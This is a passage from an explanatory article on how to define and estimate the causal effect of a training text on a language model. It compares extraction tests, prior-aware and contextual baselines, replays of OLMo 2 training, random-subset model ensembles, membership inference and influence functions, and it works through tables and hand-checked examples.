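| Diary page | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| News report | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Software license | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean over the batch | 24 | | | |

The effect for one text in one model is a single cell, such as the 60 for the diary page in run 1. Disputes over privacy or copyright usually concern this number, since the owner of the diary is complaining about a particular model. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes the question of how a text affected a particular model from the more common question of how a newly trained model would behave on average. In ordinary training, the effect on a particular model is the hardest of the three to determine, because it is the kind of individual effect that Holland said cannot be observed.

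The average effect for a batch in one model is the 24 at the foot of the first column. Formally, with G for the step at which a text was used, it is

E[Y_c(g) − Y_c(∞) | G = g]

This is an ATT, with the texts trained on at step g as the treated group. It measures how much a given model retains from the texts at a given step, so a developer can use it to compare early batches with late ones. It does not show which texts in the batch account for the effect, since an average of 24 can include effects as different as 60 and 2. Lesci and colleagues chose this estimand because it can be estimated from the checkpoints of a single run, using a method that a later section explains.

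The last column shows each text's effect averaged over many runs of a training recipe. This average describes what tends to happen when someone trains on the text with that recipe, so it is useful for choosing a recipe or finding at-risk texts before training the final model. But it can be a poor guide to any one model. The diary page's average effect is 30, which is half its effect in the released model and three times its effect in run 3.

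An average over runs can also miss an effect altogether. Suppose an outcome is −60 in every run without a certain text, but −30 in half of the runs with it and −90 in the other half. The mean is −60 either way, even though the text makes the outcome less predictable. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes estimating how the data affect the whole distribution of outcomes over runs.

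The recipe-level estimand is the oldest of the three. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) defined memorization causally for programs that label examples such as photographs. An example's memorization score is the chance that the program labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the chance after training on the dataset without that example. If the chances are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75. Feldman suggested counting a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

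*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) extended the definition to language models, with accuracy as the outcome. In a collection of news articles, a report on job discrimination printed in capital letters scored 0.65, which means that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models trained without it. An article about new stock options scored 0.04. The collection contained other articles built from the same template, so models that weren't trained on this one could still predict it. A low score can also mean that a text is too hard to learn, since models trained on some badly formatted pages learned little from them.

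The two definitions differ in how much of the other data the control includes, which is part of the recipe and so part of the estimand. Feldman removes one example and keeps everything else, while Zhang and colleagues train each model on a random quarter of the collection. If a text has three near copies, Feldman's control always includes all three. Under random quarters, a model that missed the text has about a 58% chance of having trained on at least one of them (1 − 0.75³). The text would therefore tend to get a lower score under Feldman's definition.

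### Reciting a text is not yet an effect

Many studies of memorization use a simpler test. Researchers give the model the opening of a training text and let it continue by choosing the most probable token each time. If the continuation matches the original word for word, they call the text extractable and count it as memorized.

Extraction measures only the outcome after training, which is 1 if the model reproduces the text and 0 if it does not. Lesci and colleagues point out that treating this as memorization assumes that the missing outcome is 0. The result equals the causal effect only if the model would not have produced the text without training on it.

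The assumption that a model could not reproduce a text without training on it is false for a list of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. A capable model can continue that list whether or not it trained on that copy, so the observed and counterfactual outcomes are both 1 and the effect is 0. For a random 20-digit key that appears nowhere else, the observed outcome may also be 1, but the counterfactual outcome is practically 0, so the effect is practically 1. If the model reproduces both texts, the extraction test gives them the same result because it measures only the observed outcome.

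Most real texts are somewhere between these two. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how often the zero assumption fails. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and looked for training texts whose first 25 tokens led the model to produce the next 25 exactly. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences this way. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to about 40% of them, depending on its size.

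If the new model can complete a sequence without training on exact copies of it, it must have learned enough from something else. Liu and colleagues checked a random handful of the sequences the model could still complete and found near-duplicates of every one in the data. A stricter filter, which deleted any passage sharing even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, cut the share of sequences still completed to about 1%. These were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Deleting only a text's exact copies and deleting everything that resembles it therefore give very different estimates of how much the training data mattered.

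The other 60% of sequences are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experimenters selected sequences that the original model happened to complete. A second model might have failed on some of them even if trained on the same data, so we cannot conclude that the exact copies were responsible for every completion that disappeared. But the completions that remained are enough to rule out zero as a general baseline. Such completions are probably common wherever boilerplate is common. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the search on a version of OLMo 2, software licenses were prominent among the texts the model could complete.

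### Other baselines

Zero is one of many stand-ins for the missing outcome. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *TRAP* that most memorization scores compare the probability the model gives a text with a reference, which may be a fixed cutoff, slightly altered copies of the text, or another language model. The choice of reference determines what counts as memorization. If the reference for a model trained on medical records is a general-purpose model, ordinary medical knowledge will look like memorization, even on records that neither model has trained on.

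In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) propose *contextual memorization*, which uses a stricter reference than the causal definition. They start from a thought experiment in which an English speaker and a German speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words, and so relies less on memory when reciting it. To apply this to a model, they ask how well it could have predicted the text by learning the language from the rest of its training data.

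Their outcome is the loss, the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better. When a model makes repeated passes, or epochs, through data that exclude the text, its loss on the text first falls as it learns the language. Later the loss rises, as the model begins to memorize other texts. The causal baseline is the loss at the same epoch. The contextual baseline is the lowest loss at any epoch. Both scores are the fraction by which training on the text reduces the loss below the baseline, or zero if it does not. With invented losses:

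| Epoch | Loss without the text | Loss with the text | Causal score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 62% | 50% |

At epoch 2, training on the text has already improved the prediction, but the model would have done even better an epoch later without it, so the contextual score is zero. Ghosh and colleagues prove that contextual memorization never begins earlier or scores higher than causal memorization. At epoch 4, the contextual comparison changes both the presence of the text and the length of training, so the 50% is not the effect of the text alone. The contextual score indicates whether the model has gone beyond what it could have learned from other data, which matters for judging overfitting. The causal score is more relevant for membership inference, because the difference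 at epoch 2 may already reveal that the text was in the training data.

Computing the contextual baseline exactly requires retraining the model for each text, with that text left out. As a shortcut, Ghosh and colleagues used the loss on an unseen string that is equally frequent in the language. This assumes that equally frequent strings are equally easy to learn. The shortcut worked well in their main experiments, which used artificial languages whose grammar they had written, but they acknowledge that equally frequent strings can differ in difficulty. This is a serious limitation in natural language, where most long passages occur only once, whether they are easy or hard.

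The prior-aware metric avoids retraining altogether. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a text into a prefix p and a suffix s, and count it as memorized if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m  and  P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the suffix's probability after its own prefix to exceed a threshold m. In the second, P(s) is the suffix's average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because that name is a common placeholder. If the name's probability is 0.3 after this prefix and 0.1 on average, the ratio of the two is only 3. In one real example, the suffix "South Atlantic Sea Zone" had a ratio of 4,052.

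This baseline comes from the same trained model with a different prompt. It can replace the causal baseline only if a suffix that is improbable after other prefixes would also have been improbable after its own prefix without training. Counting violates this assumption, because the numbers from 501 to 1,000 are very unlikely after a random web page but very likely after the numbers from 1 to 500. The ratio is huge although the causal effect is zero, so the metric could easily classify the list as memorized. Tiwari and colleagues set n at the average ratio for sequences known to be easy to predict, which reduces such errors but does not rule them out. The ratio can also understate the effect if training makes the model more likely to produce the suffix after every prefix, because P(s) then rises too.

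To check the metric, they trained a small model on Wikipedia articles and retrained it without each of 50 prefix-suffix pairs in turn. The logarithm of the metric's ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the causal measure, which is good enough for a rough ranking but leaves about half of the variation in the causal scores unexplained. In larger models from the Llama and OPT families, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed an extraction test failed the prior-aware one. This is strong evidence that extraction tests label many common phrases as memorized. However, these percentages are not the share of sequences on which training had no effect, because nobody retrained the larger models without those sequences.

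## Why not retrain the model without the text?

Unlike Ana, who cannot repeat the school year in the other program, a developer can run the training again and leave one text out. If the second model's score on that text were the missing outcome itself, the fundamental problem would not arise for computer programs, and researchers could do without comparison groups and the assumptions behind them.

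Strictly, retraining does not remove the problem, because the released model trained on the diary page and the retrained model is a different unit. The developer relies on what Holland called unit homogeneity, as the chemist does with two samples of metal. Here, that means assuming the two runs would have produced the same model if both had included the page. But a developer can test this assumption far better than a chemist can, by repeating the original run exactly and comparing the two sets of parameters. If every bit matches, the result depends only on inputs the developer controls, and a run without the page shows what the released model would have been without it. The assumption is then about as safe as the one people make about the light switch. The twin runs in *Learned, Then Lost* meet this standard because training was deterministic after the inserted passage.

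Retraining the model without the text works in principle, and it is often practical for small models. For large models, retraining is expensive, outsiders lack the materials, and many training programs give a different result each time they run.

### Cost, access and rounding errors

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that almost no one outside industry can train some state-of-the-art models even once. Retraining without the diary page also gives the missing outcome for that page only. A developer who wanted the missing outcome for each of a million texts would need a million more runs.

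Checkpoints can reduce the computation that retraining takes. If the original run used the page only at step 900 of 1,000, the page cannot have affected the model before then. The developer can start from a checkpoint saved at step 850 and rerun the last 150 steps without the page, which is 15% of the original run. The saving disappears if the page came early in training or if copies of it were spread throughout the data.

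A replay requires the training texts in their original order, the code and settings, and a checkpoint with its optimizer state (the record of past updates that the training program uses to compute the next ones). The diary's owner has none of these. Most independent research on replays therefore uses the few models, such as OLMo 2, whose developers publish all of this material.

A developer who has everything needed to repeat a training run may still get a different model. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A training program splits very long sums among many processors, and the order in which it combines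 the parts can vary from run to run. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in effects this small produce meaningfully different models, and a retrained model may fail on examples that its predecessor got right.

Developers can prevent rounding errors from varying between runs. PyTorch, a widely used programming library for machine learning, has a deterministic mode that replaces operations with repeatable versions and stops with an error where none exists. Results are guaranteed to repeat only on the same release of the library and the same platform. Fixing the order of additions can also slow the calculations. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes a case where it reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. The developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 nevertheless made their whole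 training system deterministic, so exact replay is possible at the largest scale. But developers have to choose determinism before training begins, because a replay has practically no chance of reproducing a run in which rounding errors varied freely.

If rounding errors can make two training runs diverge, so can removing any text. Even in an exact replay, some of the difference between the two models' scores on the diary page might have appeared if the developer had deleted an unrelated page instead. Under the definition, that part still belongs to the effect of the deletion on this model, but few people would call it memory of the diary. The developer can estimate its size by deleting a few unrelated pages in further replays.

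### Replaying parts of OLMo 2's training

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a language model learns a fact from documents that mention it. They replayed short stretches of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, using the versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

They first chose facts that the model had learned at a known time. A fact qualified if the model first answered correctly at a certain checkpoint, for example by ranking "Paris" above the other candidates after "The capital city of France is", and stayed correct at the later checkpoints they examined. They then searched the data from just before that checkpoint for documents that mentioned both France and Paris, and replaced them with unrelated documents. Finally, they retrained the model from the previous checkpoint, for 500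 steps with the smaller model and 150 with the larger one, keeping the remaining documents in the same order. They ran each condition five times, including the one with the original data.

When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a chosen fact, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the data, the model's accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half, between 17% and 44% of the data, suppressed the learning completely. They also took documents about facts that the model would learn in the next stretch and moved them earlier in training. Accuracy on those facts rose, though not to 100%.

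Replacing 44% of the data could have damaged the model in general, which would also lower its accuracy on the chosen facts. To check for this, the experimenters used all the other facts in the test as controls, and accuracy on these barely changed. Researchers use the same logic when they look for a benefit of flu vaccination before flu season, when the vaccine should have little effect.

For exam questions, which often don't name a pair of things to search for, the team used two search methods. One ranks documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, and the other by similarity of meaning as a trained model judges it. They replaced the 1,000 highest-ranking documents for each question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over three runs:

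| Model and question set | Original data | Documents with shared words replaced | Documents with similar meaning replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| 1 billion, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| 1 billion, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| 7 billion, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| 7 billion, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| 7 billion, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

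Every replacement lowered average accuracy, but never to the 25% to 28% that a model would get by always choosing the most common answer, so the documents contributed to the learning but were not its only source. In another experiment, the team kept the documents but swapped the gender of the pronouns in those that mentioned certain professions. Afterwards, the models relied less on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun referred to.

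The column for the original data shows how imperfect the replays were. The experimenters had chosen only questions that the model answered correctly at that point in its first run, so an exact replay would have scored 100%. But replays with the same starting point and the same data in the same order missed between 10% and 22% of the questions. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the differences to the way training is divided among processors. They call this noise irreducible, which was true for their setup, though deterministic training would have removed it.

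Comparing the altered replays with the first run would have overestimated the effects. For the smaller model on MMLU, replacing the documents with shared words would have seemed to lower accuracy by 24 points instead of 13.8. The extra 10 points come from picking questions the first run got right, sometimes by luck, the same problem as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues in the last section. Repeating the run with the original data gives a fair baseline and shows which effects are larger than the noise. The fall of 41.5 points on SciQ is far larger than the standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.3 points between runs. The fall of 3.8 points on MMLU is less certain, because with three runs in each condition its standard error is about 1.7 points.

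These experiments measure the effect of many documents at once, right after the model trained on them and very early in pretraining. Earlier documents on the same facts stayed in the data, and the model might have learned whatever it had missed from later ones. The same design could cover a whole training run, but it would take correspondingly more compute.

For a single text, variation between replays can exceed the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text's final log-probability has a standard deviation of 8 across identical replays. The difference between one replay with the text and one without it then has a standard deviation of about 11. This comparison could detect the diary page's effect of 60, but not the software license's effect of 2. Estimating an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 would take 128 replays with the text and 128 without it. The result would also be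 an average over replays, which may differ from the effect in the released model.

### One set of models for every text

Researchers who have to average over many training runs can reuse the same runs for every text. Feldman's definition of memorization seems to rule out this reuse, because removing one example at a time requires a new set of models for each example. Getting a standard error below 0.1 for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs.

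Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, changed the estimand slightly and avoided most of this computation. They trained a model from scratch on a random 70% of the training examples and repeated this thousands of times, drawing a new subset each time. For each example, they split the same models into those trained on it and those not trained on it. They estimated the effect of training on that example by subtracting the second group's share of correct answers from the first group's.

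The table applies this to six invented models and two of the texts from the last section:

| Model | Trained on diary page | Completes diary page | Trained on license | Completes license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Two of the three models that trained on the diary page can complete it, and none of the others can, so the estimate is 2/3. All three models that trained on the license can complete it, but so can two of the three that did not, so the estimate is 1/3.

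The method is a randomized experiment in which each unit is a whole model. Apart from the diary page, the two groups differ only by chance, in the rest of their data, their starting parameters and the order of their texts. Averaging over many models reduces the influence of these differences. Each model trains separately, so one model's subset cannot affect another model's outcome.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error of the estimate is

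√[p₁(1 − p₁)/k₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/k₀]

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the text, and k₁ and k₀ are the numbers of models in the two groups. Each product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. With 50 models in each group the standard error can therefore reach √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 0.1. An estimated effect of 0.3 would then be compatible with true effects from about 0.1 to 0.5. Halving the error takes four times as many models.

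A standard error of 0.1 may be tolerable for one text, but it is a problem when researchers search through many. If training had no effect on any of 50,000 examples and every estimate had this standard error, about 300 would still score above 0.25 by chance. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and 4,000 on each of two collections of smaller images. When there are 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained on a given image and 1,200 are not, so the standard error is at most 0.017.

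The researchers tested their estimates in two ways on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. They used the same models to estimate how training on one image affects the labeling of another, and searched for pairs in which a training image strongly helped a model label a test image. First, they compared the pairs found with two independent sets of 2,000 models. The sets yielded 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other. Second, they removed all the training images in these pairs and trained new models. As the estimates predicted, accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell, from 72% to 45% averaged over 100 runs. Overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, and nearly all of that drop came from the same test images.

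They also tried a shortcut. A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, so they trained one network on all the data and then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This cut the training time by a factor of 720 but failed to find the memorized images. The full method gave 18,099 training images a memorization score above 0.25, while the shortcut gave only 38 images a score that high. This is probably because the earlier layers had already been trained on every image, so even the models meant to exclude an image had been partly trained on it.

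Training on 70% of the data was a compromise. Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to Feldman's original definition, but fewer of them leave out any given example. With subsets of 99%, only about 40 of 4,000 models would be trained without a particular image. The estimate describes models trained on random subsets of the chosen size, which may depend more or less on a single example than a model trained on all the data. It is also an average over models trained the same way, so it would not show that the released model had memorized the diary page twice as well as usual.

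### From small images to a billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to text, training 400 models for each of three collections. Each model trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. To limit the computation, they used models of only about 112 million parameters. They also made 60 passes through the data, although the models began to overfit after about five. Developers of large language models usually make far fewer passes, so there was probably more memorization in this study than in ordinary training.

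In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind, though their purpose was to measure how well membership inference works on language models. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, which are compared with the model under examination. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and the largest trained on about 51 million web texts. Each experiment used 128 reference models trained on random halves of a collection, so for every text, about 64 models had trained on it and 64 had not.

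Their main method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), fits one bell curve to the text's losses in reference models that trained on it and another to its losses in reference models that did not. The attacker then measures the text's loss in the target model and compares the heights of the two curves at that point. Suppose the curves have means of 2.9 and 3.0, respectively, and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.9, the first curve is 1.65 times as high as the second, which is weak evidence that the model trained on the text. If the loss is 3.0, the evidence favors the conclusion that the model did not train on the text, which is wrong if it did.

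The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. When they trained models of different sizes for one pass on an amount of data suited to each size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 hardly helped, so having too few of them was not the main reason for the modest results. If every text had two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 would put their centers about 0.74 standard deviations apart. So after a single exposure, training on a typical text had a smaller effect than the ordinary variation among models.

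But when a model with 140 million parameters trained repeatedly on the same set of about 524,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after the first pass to 0.944 after the third, and was close to 1 after the thirteenth.

A detectable effect can also be far too small for the model to recite the text. Among the 1,000 texts with the strongest signs of membership in one model's training data, 713 were members. Someone would have to try about 230,000 times to have a 90% chance of making the model produce even the most easily extracted of these. LiRA and extraction tests therefore measure very different things, even though researchers have used both as evidence of memorization.

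### The same text in different runs

The reference models can also be used to measure how much the answer for one text varies between training runs. Hayes and colleagues took 128 models trained on random halves of nearly 17 million texts, and treated each model in turn as the target and the rest as references. For each text, they computed the probability that LiRA would correctly call it a member for each of the roughly 64 models trained on it. The mean probability was 0.543. The standard deviation across models for the same text averaged 0.143, and it exceeded 0.2 for many texts.

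A text with exactly those average values and bell-shaped variation would fall below 0.5 in about 38% of the models that trained on it, and LiRA would wrongly classify it as a non-member of those models. Some of this variation comes from random seeds, which determine things like a run's starting parameters and the order of its data. The models also trained on different halves of the collection, so some had seen helpful related texts that others had not. Whatever the source of the variation, a result for one model is a poor guide to the same text in another.

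Earlier work on small image classifiers found similar results. In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) put a tiny letter A in the corner of a single training image and tested whether the trained model reacted more strongly to that letter than to random patches. It often did, but the strength of the reaction varied significantly with the random seed. For some images they found no sign of memorization, which they thought might be due to chance in training.

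The problem also affects methods that estimate effects without retraining, which the next section covers. *f-INE* (2025) compares the scores that such methods give the same training example in three runs with different seeds. It measures instability as the standard deviation of an example's scores divided by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged across the full dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for the paper's proposed method than for LESS, an existing method. Stability is desirable if the goal is a recipe-level average, but it does not establish accuracy, because a stable method could give an example the same wrong score every time. If the true effect differs from run to run, a score for one particular model should differ too.

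### A single pair of models

If training hundreds of models takes too much compute, two can still provide a sound estimate. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues randomly split a collection into halves and train one model on each half with the same recipe, so exactly one model trains on each text. The estimated effect is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the text, averaged over its tokens.

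Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible splits and all the randomness of training equals the average effect of including the text when a model trains on a random half of the collection. The proof is that each split produces a random half with the text and another without it, which are what the two groups of models in the subset method would train on. One pair is therefore the smallest possible version of that experiment.

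Comparing one model trained with the text to one trained without it also gives the noisiest estimate. If the outcome is yes or no, the estimate can only be −1, 0 or 1, and its standard error can reach 0.71. Log-probabilities provide more information, but the estimate still depends on chance variation between the two training runs.

Pairs of models are more useful for averages over many texts. The expected average advantage of the model that trained on a text over the one that did not equals the generalization gap, which is a model's loss on unseen texts minus its loss on its training texts. Averaging cancels much of the noise, but not the part common to all the texts, which arises because the same two models score them all.

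The researchers used such averages to study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized collection. In one set of experiments, the collection held files on invented job applicants, each with secret codes. At the checkpoint that best predicted held-out files, the average advantage on the codes was 0.84 per token, meaning that a model trained on an applicant's file gave each token of the code about 2.3 times the probability that its partner did. After longer training, the advantage was 4.03, a ratio of about 56. These figures average over 35 pairs of settings, so the comparison between shorter and longer training is much more reliable than the score for any one applicant.

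Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used the difference to reduce memorization. They train the model for one half of the data first, then penalize the other model during training whenever its probability for a token rises too far above the first model's. Because only the second model is penalized, the difference between them reflects the penalty as well as the data, and no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of training on a text.

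## Can the effect be calculated without retraining?

Every method in the last section trains at least one more model. Influence functions avoid this by using calculus to estimate how a trained model's parameters, and therefore its score, would change if one text were missing from its training data. The counterfactual outcome is then calculated rather than observed, and the calculation depends on assumptions about how training responds to data. Researchers can check it by retraining some models and comparing the results.

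Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017. The formula is

θ(without x) ≈ θ + (1/N)·H⁻¹·∇L(θ, x)

Here θ is the trained model's parameters, x is the training text in question, and N is the number of training texts. L(θ, x) is the model's loss on x, and the gradient ∇L(θ, x) lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves around θ, averaged over all the training data. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is the matrix version of dividing by H.

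The formula follows from the fact that, when training has minimized the average loss, the gradients of the loss on all the texts sum to zero. Removing x takes its gradient out of the sum, so the parameters move until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. They have to move further where the loss curves less, because the gradient changes more slowly there, which is why the formula divides by the curvature.

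### A case to check by hand

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single parameter θ. The loss on a number x is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 4. The gradient of the loss on 10 is θ − 10, or −6, and the curvature is 1 everywhere, so H⁻¹ = 1. The formula predicts that without the 10, the parameter would be

4 + (1/4)·1·(−6) = 2.5

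The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the formula gets the direction right but predicts only three quarters of the change. It falls short because it extends the rate of change at full weight in a straight line, while the actual rate increases as the 10 loses weight. Halving the 10's weight moves the mean from 4 to 3.14, and removing the other half moves it from 3.14 to 2. The second move is larger because the total weight is smaller by then, so the same reduction has a larger effect on the mean.

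When one number is removed from a mean of N numbers, the formula predicts (N − 1)/N of the true change, which is 99.9% when N is 1,000. For a group, the formula adds up the individual predictions, so when half the data is removed at once, it predicts only half the change. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that adding up individual predictions ignores interactions between examples, such as those between near-duplicates.

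Another linear approximation converts the shift in the parameter into an effect on an outcome. The loss on the number 10 is 18 when θ = 4 and would be 32 when θ = 2, so training on the 10 reduced the loss on it by 14. Multiplying the gradient, −6, by the predicted shift, −1.5, gives an estimated reduction of 9.

### Why large networks break the assumptions

The derivation requires a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl, so that training reaches the same lowest point wherever it starts. The Hessian must have an inverse, which requires the bowl to curve upward in every direction. Training must also converge, meaning it continues until it reaches the bottom. Some simple regression models meet all three conditions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that large networks generally meet none of them, because they have many equally good solutions and developers usually stop training before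 reaching any of them.

Suppose the four-number model instead has two parameters, a and b, and predicts their sum. Every pair that adds up to 4 is equally good, so the loss is flat in one direction. The formula can't be computed because H has no inverse, since inverting it would require dividing by zero. Practitioners get around this by adding a positive number, the damping term, to each diagonal entry of H. With a damping term of 1, the formula predicts a sum of 3 instead of 2.5, because damping holds the parameters closer to their trained values.

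Now suppose the original one-parameter model stopped training early, at θ = 5. Further training on 1, 2 and 3 would move it from 5 to 2. But a third of that move, from 5 to 4, would have happened even with the 10 still in the data.

H is also very large. For a model with a billion parameters, it has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to a language model with 52 billion parameters.

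### An accurate answer to a different question

By 2022, several studies had found that influence functions poorly predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining (deleting one example and training again) in neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the mismatch into five parts. Two are calculation errors, from the straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse of H. The other three, which accounted for most of the mismatch, arise because the formula estimates something different from leave-one-out retraining. It describes retraining that starts from the finished model instead of from scratch, damping holds the parameters near their old values, and the formula leaves out the effect of training for longer.

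Bae and colleagues then defined the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the quantity that practical influence functions do approximate. Computing it means adjusting the finished model to raise its loss on the removed example, while penalizing changes to its parameters and to its other predictions. They tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, deleting 20 examples one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the changes in test loss that influence functions predicted and those under each procedure. A value of 1 means both put the deletions in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

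| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, correlations of 0.2 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so the first column shows no detectable relationship. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. The PBRF is useful for finding mislabeled examples, but it describes an edit to a finished model instead of a model that never trained on the example.

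Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found the same problem in a model simple enough to calculate precisely. They ranked training examples by the effect of taking one extra training step on each, then by the inverse-Hessian formula. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated, though neither was wrong. Two attribution methods that disagree may therefore be estimating different things.

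Practical influence functions also make errors. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. In one task, EK-FAC found 70% of the source documents when each fact had one source, but 45% when each had 50. One cause of the errors is that the gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned a token almost perfectly, its gradient nearly vanishes, even if that token taught the model the fact. A well-memorized text could therefore get too low a score. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

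Finding a fact's sources is easier to test than predicting the effect of removing them. If 50 documents state the same fact, deleting one may change almost nothing. But when Yu and colleagues ran a separate test that did involve retraining, removing the factor also improved the results of all three methods they tried.

### Differentiating through the training run

The classical formula uses only the finished model, so it doesn't account for when the model trained on a text. Researchers can instead use unrolled differentiation, which calculates how a small change in a text's weight would carry through every later training step.

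Suppose the one-parameter model starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each number in turn. In the order 10, 1, 2, 3, the parameter goes to 5, 3, 2.5 and finally 2.75. The first step contributed 5, and each of the three later steps halved that contribution, so the effect of the 10 on the final value is 5 × ½ × ½ × ½, or 0.625. Retraining without the 10 confirms this, because the parameter then ends at 2.125. If the 10 comes last, its effect is about 3.94. The calculation is exact here because the final value is a linear function of the weight on the 10, but in a neural network it is an approximation.

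Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that unrolled differentiation approaches the classical formula in long training runs that settle at a local minimum, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The proof requires some technical conditions but not a convex loss, which helps explain why influence functions can be informative about neural networks.

In their distributional method, they train a model many times on the full data and calculate a shift for each run. The shifted models are a predicted sample of models trained without the text.

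They checked this by retraining a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, leaving out one example at a time. For single runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was near zero, because the random seed affected the outcome far more than the missing example did. When they averaged each outcome over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9. The calculation therefore captured the recipe-level average, but detecting this took many runs of a tiny network.

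In another experiment on the same task, they removed random groups of examples and ranked the groups by their effect on the mean outcome and on its variance. Only 8% of the groups in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other, about as many as expected by chance. Of the methods they tested, only unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance well.

### Predictions for one particular model

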